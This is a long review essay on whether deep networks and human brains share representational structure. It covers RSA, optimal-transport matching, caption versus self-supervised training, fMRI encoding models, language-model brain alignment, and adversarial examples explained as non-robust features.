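Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) asked in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* whether networks' agreement with people extends to individual objects. They compared human judgments of all 1,854 THINGS objects with 24 trained networks and three untrained designs.

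RSA results differed little between types of training. Correlations with the human distances were about 0.4 for networks trained on labels and for most self-supervised networks, about 0.45 for most self-supervised networks that were then trained on labels, and about 0.5 for CLIP networks.

RSA relies on knowing which object is which, but Takahashi and colleagues withheld this information. Their method has to work out which row of the network's table is the robin from the distances alone, much as Jha and colleagues lined up text-embedding models without paired passages. The method, called *Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport*, looks for the assignment that minimizes

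Σ (D*ᵢⱼ* − D′*ₖₗ*)² Γ*ᵢₖ* Γ*ⱼₗ*

where D*ᵢⱼ* is the human distance between objects *i* and *j*, D′*ₖₗ* is the network's distance between objects *k* and *l*, and Γ*ᵢₖ* is the weight with which the method assigns human object *i* to network object *k*. If every object gets exactly one partner, this amounts to reordering one table until it differs as little as possible from the other.

A high RSA score doesn't guarantee that this will work. In the earlier example of two birds and two tools, the person's and the model's rankings correlated at 0.94. If we treat the ranks as distances, the correct assignment gives a total squared difference of 2, counting each pair once. But swapping the robin with the hammer and the sparrow with the saw gives the same total, and no assignment gives a smaller one, so we can't tell from the distances which objects are the birds.

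With 1,854 objects, there are too many possible assignments to check them all, so a search may return a poor one. Takahashi and colleagues ran 500 searches for each network. They reported the assignment that fitted the distances best and, separately, the one that matched the most objects correctly. The table leaves out one self-supervised method, which is described below.

| Training | RSA correlation | Objects matched (best-fitting assignment) | Broad categories matched (most accurate assignment) |
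|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | about 0.4 | chance | about 25% |
| Labels | about 0.4 | up to about 10% | mostly above 40% |
| Self-supervised, then labels | about 0.45 | up to about 10% | mostly above 40% |
| Captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% for several networks | mostly above 40% |

A method that uses only distances matched 26% of the objects correctly for one CLIP network, and it usually assigned the others to something similar in meaning. A random assignment gets one object right on average and about 15% of the broad categories.

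Most of the other networks trained on labels or captions, however, did no better than chance in their best-fitting assignments. They matched about 10% of the objects only in the most accurate of the 500 assignments, which nobody could identify without knowing the answers. Even in its most accurate assignment, the best self-supervised network matched only 1.5%.

The most informative comparison is between versions of the same network trained with and without labels. SimCLR is a self-supervised method that trains a network to pair altered views of the same photograph. Three SimCLR networks of different depths learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, and a second version of each, with the same design and photographs, then learned the ImageNet labels. Without labels, none of the three matched more objects than chance, and the shallowest matched none. With labels, the two deeper networks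 matched about 10% of objects.

This is good evidence that human labels supply some of the fine structure that networks share with people, but it is not conclusive because the second versions also had more training. A stricter comparison would give the first versions the same amount of extra training, either without labels or with random ones.

A network could also fail the matching test despite having fine structure. It could order the animals much as people do but place the whole group in the wrong position relative to food and vehicles, and the search might then go wrong for every animal. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision networks often make such broad errors.

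Self-supervised networks formed coarse human-like groups. When Takahashi and colleagues clustered each network's representations, the clusters from SimCLR and a similar method matched human categories such as animal, food and vehicle almost as well as those from networks trained on labels. One of these self-supervised networks had learned from a billion Instagram pictures, so the way ImageNet's creators collected photographs can't fully explain the likeness.

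The exception was a self-supervised network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Its clusters matched human categories poorly, and so did those of a version that had also learned labels. The broad categories therefore depend on the learning method but not on labels. This counts somewhat against calling them natural to the data, since natural categories should emerge whatever the learning method.

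Takahashi and colleagues suggest that infants may form broad categories in a similar way before they learn to speak, but they did not test infants. They also point out that choosing the odd one out of three different objects encourages people to compare meanings more than appearances. This favours networks that have learned from words, so part of CLIP's advantage may come from the test.

### The same pictures with and without captions

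Most comparisons between CLIP and self-supervised networks are unfair because CLIP learned from far more pictures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training two networks of the same design on the same 10 million pictures. One also learned from the captions, as CLIP does. The other learned from the pictures alone, using DINO, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2.

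CLIP and DINO were about equally accurate on ImageNet classes (65.8% and 66.4%). CLIP was much better at recognizing car models (75% against 54%) and bird species (52% against 43%), but slightly worse at recognizing flower types (79% against 81%).

Liu and colleagues then looked for pairs of pictures that one network represented as very similar and the other did not. The pairs that only CLIP treated as similar tended to show the same type of object or contain the same printed words, while those that only DINO treated as similar tended to share colours or style. Training with captions had therefore changed which properties the network emphasised, even though its accuracy on ImageNet was about the same. CLIP's emphasis on types of object was closer to that of humans. Its sensitivity to printed words is less helpful, since a mug and a lorry with the same logo have little else in common.

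Captions also help networks predict how people learn new categories. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) describes two tasks. In the first, 91 people gave pictures of objects to one of two cartoon dinosaurs with opposite tastes; for example, one might like metallic things and the other non-metallic things. People had to discover the rule from feedback, and no picture appeared twice. In the second, 82 people chose between two pictures whose rewards depended on a similar property.

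For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a simple model on the network's representations, giving it the same examples and feedback as a participant, and used it to predict that person's next choice. CLIP networks took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second.

CLIP's lead does not come only from its larger training sets. Demircan and colleagues compared networks trained on the same set of about 15 million pictures, some with captions, some with SimCLR and some with both. At every network size, the networks trained with captions predicted people's choices better than those trained with SimCLR, and the networks trained with both predicted them best.

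Demircan and colleagues warn that this comparison may still be unfair, because a caption can contain more information than a second view of the same picture. Their categories also came from human judgments of similarity, since psychologists had extracted the dimensions "metallic", "food" and "animal" from THINGS data. The experiment is good evidence that captions help a network learn human categories, but it can't show whether captions would help with categories people don't already use.

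Captions helped less in *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which used the same family of networks to predict how pleasant, exciting or beautiful people found various pictures. Small and large networks trained with captions explained 4 to 5 percentage points more of the predictable variation than those trained with SimCLR, but medium-sized networks showed no reliable difference. OpenAI's original CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures, explained another 12 points more than the best network in this family, so the pictures evidently mattered too. Captions may have helped simply because some, such as "a beautiful sunset", describe how someone felt about the picture.

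*Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, an earlier study by Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), also found that caption training improved predictions of people's ratings when the models' design and training pictures stayed the same. But it found no evidence that captions improved predictions of activity in the visual parts of the brain. If they don't, words may affect how people judge pictures more than how they see them.

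There are reasons to be cautious about the brain result. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, by Conwell, Prince and colleagues, found that many networks with clearly different representations predicted brain activity about equally well, which suggests that the usual methods are too flexible to detect some differences. For *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues trained vision networks to predict a language model's representations of scene descriptions. A press release, idw's *Study* (2025), reports that these networks matched human brain responses better than leading image classifiers did. This does not directly contradict the earlier finding, because classifiers also learn from human words, as labels.

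### Predicting similarity from descriptions alone

If words account for much of the likeness, descriptions alone should predict which things people find similar. Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Words are all you need?* with pictures of animals, furniture and vegetables, video clips of activities, and recordings of emotional speech. Some people described each item in a sentence or a few short tags, and others rated how similar pairs of items were. The researchers then used language models to measure how similar the descriptions were.

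For comparison, the study also tested 611 networks that processed the pictures, clips or recordings directly. In all three media, descriptions generally predicted human ratings better than these networks did. For the video clips, predictions from the best tag-based method correlated with human ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the best video network.

The number of words mattered a great deal. A single good tag per clip gave a correlation of only 0.35 with people's similarity judgments. The video collection's official class labels, the kind networks usually learn from, gave 0.64. Such labels therefore capture much of what people consider similar, but noticeably less than a full set of tags does.

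Combining descriptions with networks gave the best predictions of human similarity judgments in every medium. Each therefore contains information about those judgments that the other lacks, which is hard to explain if the judgments reflect only the similarity of words.

The comparison also favours descriptions, because the describers were asked about the same thing as the raters. For the clips, the raters judged how similar the *activities* were, and the describers described the activity. In the speech experiment, both groups were asked about emotions. The networks had no such guidance, so they might have represented two clips as similar because both took place on grass. All the descriptions were in English and the new participants all lived in the United States, so the results may not hold for other languages and cultures.

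It is also unclear whether language shapes human categories or only records them. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues reasoned in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (2022) that similar things are likely to evoke similar descriptions. If that is right, descriptions predict similarity because people describe the similarities they have already noticed.

### Do words reflect real divisions?

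A defender of convergence could accept that networks learn many categories from words but argue that the words reflect real divisions. People presumably have a word for tigers because tigers have so much in common. Established words have also had a long time to prove useful for prediction. If words do reflect real divisions, captions would help a network find divisions that exist anyway, just as a textbook helps a student learn about chemical elements.

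A comparison with monkeys gives this reply some support. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) examined the brain activity of four people and six macaques as they viewed the same 1,000 photographs. The researchers measured the people's activity with fMRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, and the monkeys' with implanted electrodes. They then tried to predict the responses from the representations of vision networks, which processed the photographs, and of language models, which processed only captions that people had written for the photographs.

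The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual responses. Early visual areas respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to more complex features such as objects.

| Brain area | Vision networks without captions | Vision networks trained with captions | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, later visual areas | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, later visual areas | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
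| Human, early visual areas | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual area (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Language models predicted activity in the later visual areas about equally well in humans and macaques. Macaques have no language, so successfully predicting brain activity from captions can't by itself be evidence that language has reshaped the brain. Conwell and colleagues call this argument the "monkey razor".

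Language could still have an additional effect in people, so the researchers examined the part of the human response that macaque activity did not predict. The best vision network alone accounted for 18.4% of the explained variation in the human responses, and the best language model alone for 14.6%, whereas language models should have done better if language were responsible for the difference between the species. In an earlier analysis of this remainder, *Is visual cortex really “language-aligned”?* (Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024) found an average correlation of 0.187 for vision networks and 0.095 for language models.

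The monkey study suggests that captions describe similarities a primate can see without words, so language is less likely to have created the broad categories that networks share with people. But the study can't show that those categories exist in the world independently of primate perception, because macaques have eyes and brains much like ours and could share our biases. The monkeys and humans also had different experience of natural scenes, and the researchers recorded their brain activity in different ways, so small differences between the species are hard to interpret.

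In *Throwing light on black boxes*, López-Rubio concludes that categories such as chairs, tables and airplanes are naturally present in pictures of scenes and not made by humans. Some networks that learn to classify scenes, such as dining rooms and airports, develop individual units that respond to these objects, although nobody labelled the objects. Networks that learn to generate realistic scenes develop similar units, and switching one on can add an object in a suitable place.

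This conclusion goes too far. People call a room a dining room largely because it has a table and chairs, so training a network on scene labels indirectly rewards it for detecting them. López-Rubio also defines a natural visual category as one whose concept is useful for human thinking, and the procedure for identifying units is designed to find ones that people can interpret, so a unit that detected a useful but unfamiliar pattern would not count. López-Rubio notes that some network designs learn the same task without developing interpretable units, so the pictures alone do not determine the categories.

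The reply about words also works better for "tiger" than for "weed" or "vegetable". A weed is any plant that grows where people don't want it, and "vegetable" is a category from cookery, not botany. Captions would teach a network all three in the same way. The caption-trained network in the study by Liu and colleagues improved both at bird species, which biologists recognize, and at car models, which manufacturers invented. So the fact that a network learned a category from captions isn't evidence about whether the category marks a real division.

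### A design that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary the labels, the photographs and the test items separately. To test the effect of labels, researchers could train identical networks on the same photographs with no text, with ordinary captions, or with invented labels that contain as much information as captions but cut across human categories. An invented label might depend on the camera angle and background brightness. If these labels also made a network more human-like, the benefit would come from the additional information rather than from human categories, a possibility Demircan and colleagues raise.

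Captions in different languages would provide another test. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. If captions determine a network's categories, a network trained with Russian captions should separate the two shades more sharply than one trained with English captions for the same pictures.

To test the effect of photographers' choices, researchers could use pictures that nobody composed, such as those from cameras triggered by passing animals. Takahashi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned to connect words with objects from recordings made by a camera on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Researchers could train another network on the same recordings without the words and compare the two.

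The test items should include things that the participants can't name. People who know nothing about beetles could judge which ones look alike, and biologists could compare the networks' groups with the beetles' DNA. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

| Experiment | If labels and captions cause the likeness | If photographers' choices cause it | If real divisions cause it |
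|---|---|---|---|
| Train without labels or captions | Likeness falls | Little change | Little change |
| Train with captions on pictures that nobody composed | Little change | Likeness falls | Little change |
| Test on things without familiar names | Likeness falls | Likeness falls if people seldom photograph them | Little change |
| Compare groups of unnamed things with their DNA | No match | No match | Match |

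The evidence on labels suggests that the causes work together. Networks trained without labels or captions lose most of their agreement with people on individual objects but still form many of the same broad groups.

There is much less evidence about photographs. In the study of how people feel about pictures, networks trained on 4.5 million indoor scenes did much worse than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. The choice of pictures clearly matters, but people assembled both collections, so the comparison can't show how a network would sort things if nobody had chosen its pictures.

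## Comparing networks with brain recordings

Brain recordings let researchers compare networks with brains without asking anyone to name things or judge their similarity. They present the same pictures or sentences to a person and a network, record the person's brain responses, and measure how well the network's representations match them. Conwell and colleagues relied on brain recordings in their monkey study because macaques can't describe what they see.

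### Fitting a map

Most studies of people use fMRI, which divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each a few millimetres across or less. The usual method, an *encoding model*, predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's representation. A common version looks for the weights *w* that minimize

Σ (*yᵢ* − *w* · *xᵢ*)² + λ|*w*|²

where *yᵢ* is the voxel's response to picture *i*, *xᵢ* is the network's representation of that picture, and λ sets a penalty on large weights, which makes the map less likely to fit noise. The researchers then predict the responses to new pictures. The network's score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

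For example, the toy network described earlier represented a robin as (4, 1), a sparrow as (3, 1) and a hammer as (1, 3). If a voxel's responses to them are 9, 7 and 5, the weights 2 and 1 predict all three exactly. If we multiply the network's second number by ten, which makes the robin and the hammer much more alike, the weights 2 and 0.1 also predict them exactly. A fitted map can therefore show that a network contains the information needed to predict the brain's responses, but not that the network and the brain place the same things close together. RSA fits no weights, so the change would affect its result.

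### How different systems can fit equally well

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested these methods on a case with a known answer. They put an artificial network in place of the brain and checked which of six candidate designs predicted it best. One candidate always had the right design. Linear maps usually gave it the highest score, but for several layers a wrong design scored higher. In one case, a researcher relying on the maps would have concluded that a network had feedback connections when it had none. CKA always ranked the correct design first, though some others scored nearly as high.

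This is a serious problem for inferring the brain's wiring from a good fit. It matters less here, because two systems with different wiring could still categorize things similarly.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched short video clips. With linear maps, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual region. These networks included a self-supervised video network, a network trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene, and CLIP. Networks did less well against the same benchmark when compared using representational similarity analysis (RSA).

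Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. Each visual region in one person's brain resembles some regions of another person's brain more than others, and this pattern is stable across people. A network that resembles an early visual area should therefore resemble later areas less. No network reproduced these patterns as well as another brain did, and the video networks with the highest ordinary scores often did badly on this test. A network can apparently predict many regions because it contains features useful for each, without closely resembling any one region.

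### Universal dimensions

An overall score also doesn't show which parts of a network's representation match the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, therefore scored more than 200,000 dimensions separately. Each dimension was a principal component of one layer's representation. Principal components are uncorrelated directions of variation, ranked from most variation to least.

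They gave every dimension two scores, based on 872 photographs:

universality = median of *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *rₘ*

brain similarity = mean of *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*₈

Here *r*₁ is how accurately a linear map from another network predicts the dimension, and *b*₁ is how accurately a map from one person's fMRI responses predicts it. Researchers usually predict brain responses from the network, which lets the map ignore any part of the network unrelated to the brain. Computing *b*₁ reverses the direction, so those parts get low scores.

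Each dimension was scored on how widely networks shared it and how well it matched the brain recordings. Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, so they were specific to one network and absent from the recordings. A small minority scored high on both. Hardly any matched the brain well but appeared in only a few networks. The table shows the rank correlation between the two scores, before and after correcting for the tendency of larger components to score higher on both.

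| Networks compared | Dimensions | Correlation | Allowing for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of one design, different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 designs, same task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 of one design, different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained, one design | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The correlation was highest for untrained networks, so it isn't by itself evidence of learning. But the dimensions that untrained networks shared matched the brain much less closely, and in late layers they mostly reflected broad gradients of light and dark. In trained networks, the 100 most universal dimensions of a late layer grouped photographs into clusters such as people, animals, food and sports. Distances between photographs along these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with distances between their captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

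These results are more direct evidence about whether categories are natural for the data than an overall brain score is, because a high overall score could come from something peculiar to one design or task. Chen and Bonner varied the design and the task while the networks learned from much the same kind of pictures, then identified the dimensions that stayed the same. The brain also learns, though with a very different history, and it shares mainly those dimensions with the networks.

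But universality is relative to the networks tested. As Chen and Bonner point out, if every network in a set had learned to count red pixels, that useless feature would count as universal. The common-cause problem therefore remains, although comparing the networks with the brain makes it less severe. In a preliminary test, networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like, but people had taken all of the pictures.

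The evidence also mostly concerns coarse structure. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, its RSA match with the brain improved slightly on average. Five dimensions may be enough to separate people from food, but they could hardly capture the differences among a hundred breeds of dog. fMRI may also miss fine distinctions, because each voxel averages over many neurons.

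### Changing the pictures

If a way of sorting is natural for the data, a network trained on different data should sort differently. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision network, on 10 million images each: one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells.

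Training made all three copies of the network more similar to the brain, but the copy trained on everyday photographs matched it best, even in the earliest visual area. Some of this similarity therefore seems to come from patterns common to many kinds of image, and the rest from training on images roughly like what people see. The comparison somewhat favours the copy trained on everyday photographs, because the test pictures were also everyday scenes, a kind of picture the other two had not been trained on.

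Raugel and colleagues also found that larger networks matched the brain slightly better. The average correlation across voxels rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Larger networks also produce longer lists of numbers, so part of this gain may come from the fitted map having more inputs.

### When better vision networks stop fitting better

For some years, networks that recognized objects more accurately also predicted activity in the visual cortex better. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that this trend has ended. They compared networks with recordings from the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognizing objects. The fit improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained about half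 of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, more accurate networks tended to fit worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet photographs more accurately than people do, fitted no better than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks succeed by using features that primates don't. They asked people to mark the parts of pictures that mattered for recognition. The most accurate networks relied less on those parts than some weaker networks did, and more on things like backgrounds and watermarks. Training networks to rely on the same parts as people improved their fit to the monkey recordings, so the decline isn't inevitable.

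The networks in that comparison differed in many ways besides accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, had more control because they trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of training pictures. They summarized the results with two formulas, in which 1 is the best possible score and *C* is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

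fit to visual cortex = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^−0.16

fit to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 *C*^−0.06

Increasing the computation a hundredfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, raises the predicted fit to the visual cortex from about 0.35 to 0.42, and the formula limits this fit to 0.48. The predicted fit to behaviour, measured by which objects primates confuse with one another, rises from about 0.19 to 0.39 and keeps rising with more computation, though the formula may not hold far beyond the sizes tested. This measure differs from the odd-one-out judgments, on which Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no benefit from better classification.

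The results were similar for self-supervised networks. Adding training pictures helped more than enlarging the networks, but the kind of picture also mattered. Networks trained only on pictures of places fell below the general trend, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

The evidence for a plateau is stronger than the evidence for a decline, because the plateau appears even when researchers control the training. Either result counts against the idea that networks and brains approach a single representation as networks improve. Networks may learn what they share with the visual cortex well before they reach their best performance.

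### Language models

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, tested the Platonic representation hypothesis for language models by reviewing 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025. They reasoned that if capable models converge on a representation of reality, and brains represent the same reality, then whatever makes models converge should also bring them closer to brains.

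Several of the studies found that larger and more capable models fitted the brain recordings better. In one, each doubling of model size improved the fit by about the same amount. But in another, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, fitted nearly as well as models trained on billions. Training models on many tasks through written instructions improved the fit by 6% on average in one study, but made no significant difference in another that took account of model size.

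The results for multimodal training were more consistent. Models that had learned from pictures, video or sound as well as text generally fitted brain recordings better, especially in regions that deal with meaning. In one study the advantage appeared in regions for language and social understanding but not in visual areas.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports the hypothesis, but they judged each study's support qualitatively. Also, 22 of the 25 studies used encoding models, so the same weakness could affect most of them.

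Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) showed how serious this weakness can be in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*. They compared trained language models of various sizes with untrained versions of the same models. Even among the untrained models, larger ones predicted reading times and brain responses better than smaller ones. An untrained network mixes recent words at random, and when there are thousands of these mixtures, some will usually help a fitted map predict the data.

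Lin and colleagues then subtracted each untrained model's score from its trained counterpart's. In 14 of 20 comparisons, the difference shrank significantly as models grew, and on three of the five datasets it fell to zero once models had a few billion parameters. They suggest that language models and human sentence processing may be substantially misaligned, and more so as models grow. This conclusion may be too strong, because equal scores don't show that trained and untrained models predict the same part of the brain response. But a score that rises with model size is not enough to establish convergence.

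*Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 language models with fMRI recordings using RSA, which does not fit weights. Similarity to the brain still rose with model size and the amount of training data. This is better evidence for the trend than results that depend on fitted weights, but an untrained control would be useful here too, because Gröger and colleagues found that width can also inflate scores that involve no fitting.

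A more direct test than correlation is to change how well a model matches the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models deliberately made to match brain responses poorly, and concludes from their performance that a good match is necessary for linguistic competence. But removing the information that predicts brain responses could easily remove other useful information.

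Language models usually match the brain best in their middle layers. López-Cardona and colleagues explain that the last layers specialize in the training task, such as predicting the next word, while middle layers contain more general information about meaning. If so, the match probably doesn't depend on brains and models doing the same task. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) mentions a similar proposal by Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth, that brains and models share features rather than goals. The question of categories is about shared features. However, one of the reviewed studies found that activity in the best-matching layers also varies along more independent directions, which could help a fitted map predict brain recordings whatever those directions represent.

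### Brain responses and perceived similarity

Even a network that matched the visual cortex perfectly might not sort things as people do, because the cortex matches people's judgments only loosely. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* compared the two in eight people who had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. The average correlation between a person's judgments and the distances between that person's fMRI responses to the photographs was 0.146. It was 0.198 for responses predicted by an encoding model, perhaps because predictions contain less noise than recordings. People with similar judgments were no more likely than others to have similar brain responses.

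*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) found a closer match by combining the judgments of 63 people, who sometimes arranged photographs and sometimes only captions. Their combined judgments of the photographs predicted distances in the brain responses of eight other people, with a correlation of up to 0.363 in later visual areas. Judgments of the captions reached 0.353, and they still predicted those responses when the researchers used only people who had not yet seen the photographs.

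These correlations are higher partly because the researchers weighted the 63 people to fit the brain data and reported the best-matching region. Averaging also removes individual differences. The averaged arrangements of photographs and captions correlated at 0.781, but one person's arrangement of photographs correlated with another person's arrangement of captions at only 0.161 on average.

Simkova and colleagues suggest that the shared arrangement reflects stable relations in the external world. But people wrote the captions after looking at the photographs, so the captions could reflect what stands out to human vision. The result is therefore good evidence that the arrangement is natural for humans, but weaker evidence that it reflects relations in the world itself.

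Making a model match people's judgments more closely can make it worse at predicting their brain responses. In the eight-person study, adjusting each person's encoding model to fit that person's judgments raised its correlation with those judgments from 0.192 to 0.377 but reduced its accuracy at predicting brain responses by about 9%.

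## Features that predict well but look arbitrary to people

Linsley and colleagues suggested that the most accurate vision networks succeed partly by using features that primates don't. One way to look for such features is to change a photograph so slightly that people can't see the difference, then check whether the network's answer changes. Researchers call a small change chosen to cause an error an *adversarial perturbation*, and the altered picture an *adversarial example*. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network recognized a photograph of a panda, but classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too faint for people to notice.

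Adversarial examples are a security problem, but they also help researchers study what networks rely on. If changing a picture alters the network's answer but not a person's, the network's answer must depend on a feature of the picture that makes no difference to the person. Researchers can then ask whether this feature is an accident of one network or a pattern that helps classify new pictures.

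### Changes that mislead more than one network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples for every network they studied and every picture they tried. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly. Much smaller changes, chosen for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

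To test whether the errors come from accidental blind spots particular to each network, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5% to 8% in networks trained on the other, compared with a little over 2% for random noise of the same size. Enlarging the perturbations raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while equally large random noise still caused less than 3%.

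Networks with no training pictures in common became sensitive to some of the same patterns. This agreement does not make them more similar to people.

### How weak features add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tiny changes to a picture can have large effects on a network's answer. A picture contains thousands of numbers, and a network adds up evidence from all of them. If every number changes slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the total can change a lot. They demonstrated this with a very simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after changes that left the digits easy for people to read.

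*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical model of the same effect. Suppose the label *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and each picture has 10,000 independent features, each a random number with mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 1. A single feature barely helps predict the label, because its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

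The average of all 10,000 features is much more informative. Its mean is also 0.03*y*, but averaging divides the standard deviation by √10,000, or 100, which leaves 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average is correct 99.87% of the time.

If someone shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, no individual feature looks unusual, because the shift is only 6% of a feature's standard deviation. But the average also moves by 0.06, which changes its mean from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, and it now gives the correct answer only 0.13% of the time. Random noise is much less harmful than a chosen perturbation because, if each feature moves by 0.06 in a random direction, the shifts almost cancel out and accuracy hardly changes.

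Tsipras and colleagues also include one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature has the same 95% accuracy with or without the shift. To do better, it must also use the weak features. They prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on the original pictures can have at most 19% accuracy after the worst possible shift. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

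The model may also explain why perturbations carry over from one network to another. If the weak features predict the label, any network trained on the same kind of data can reduce its error by using them, so the same shift will tend to cause mistakes in all those networks.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a general account. They define a feature *f* as any function that takes a picture *x* and gives a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all the pictures. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if it is positively correlated with the label:

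E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over all pictures and their labels. A feature is *robustly useful* if it remains correlated with the label even after the most harmful permitted change to each picture:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The minimum is taken over every permitted change δ, such as all changes below a certain size. A useful *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but fails the second. The features in the example above have the following values.

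| Feature | Correlation with the label | After the worst shift of up to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the 10,000 weak features, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| The strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The average of the weak features predicts labels best of the three, but it isn't robust. Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting labels, so it doesn't favor the strong feature. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

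Whether a feature is robust also depends on which changes people choose to count as small. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this for two classes whose members form bell-shaped clouds of points. Suppose one feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A second feature averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The class averages are 2 apart on the first feature and only 0.2 apart on the second, but those distances equal 2 and 10 standard deviations. The second feature therefore separates the classes much better, even though a change of 0.2 is enough to move a picture from one class to the other.

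In this setting, Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance, one that fits the data and one that limits the perturbation. In Watanabe's terms, the statistics of the data weight properties differently from people's idea of a small change.

### Rebuilding the training photographs

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and trucks. They needed a network that made little use of these features, so they used *adversarial training*, which trains a network to classify pictures correctly even after the most harmful small changes the method can find.

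For each training photograph, the researchers picked another photograph at random and adjusted it until the adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as the original. They gave the result the original's label. The rebuilt picture should contain the features of the original that this network uses, while its other features come from an unrelated photograph and don't predict the label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way. For comparison, they also rebuilt the photographs using an ordinarily trained network.

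The table shows accuracy on the original test photographs, before and after perturbation. The perturbations were equivalent in size to changing every colour value by about one step on a scale of 255.

| Training pictures | Training method | Unaltered test photographs | Perturbed test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% |
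| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing the training pictures but not the training method raised accuracy under perturbation from 4.5% to 48.2%. A network's vulnerability to perturbation therefore depends at least partly on which features its training pictures contain. The result was similar when the new network had a different design from the one used to rebuild the pictures, so the pictures were not simply passing on one network's connection strengths.

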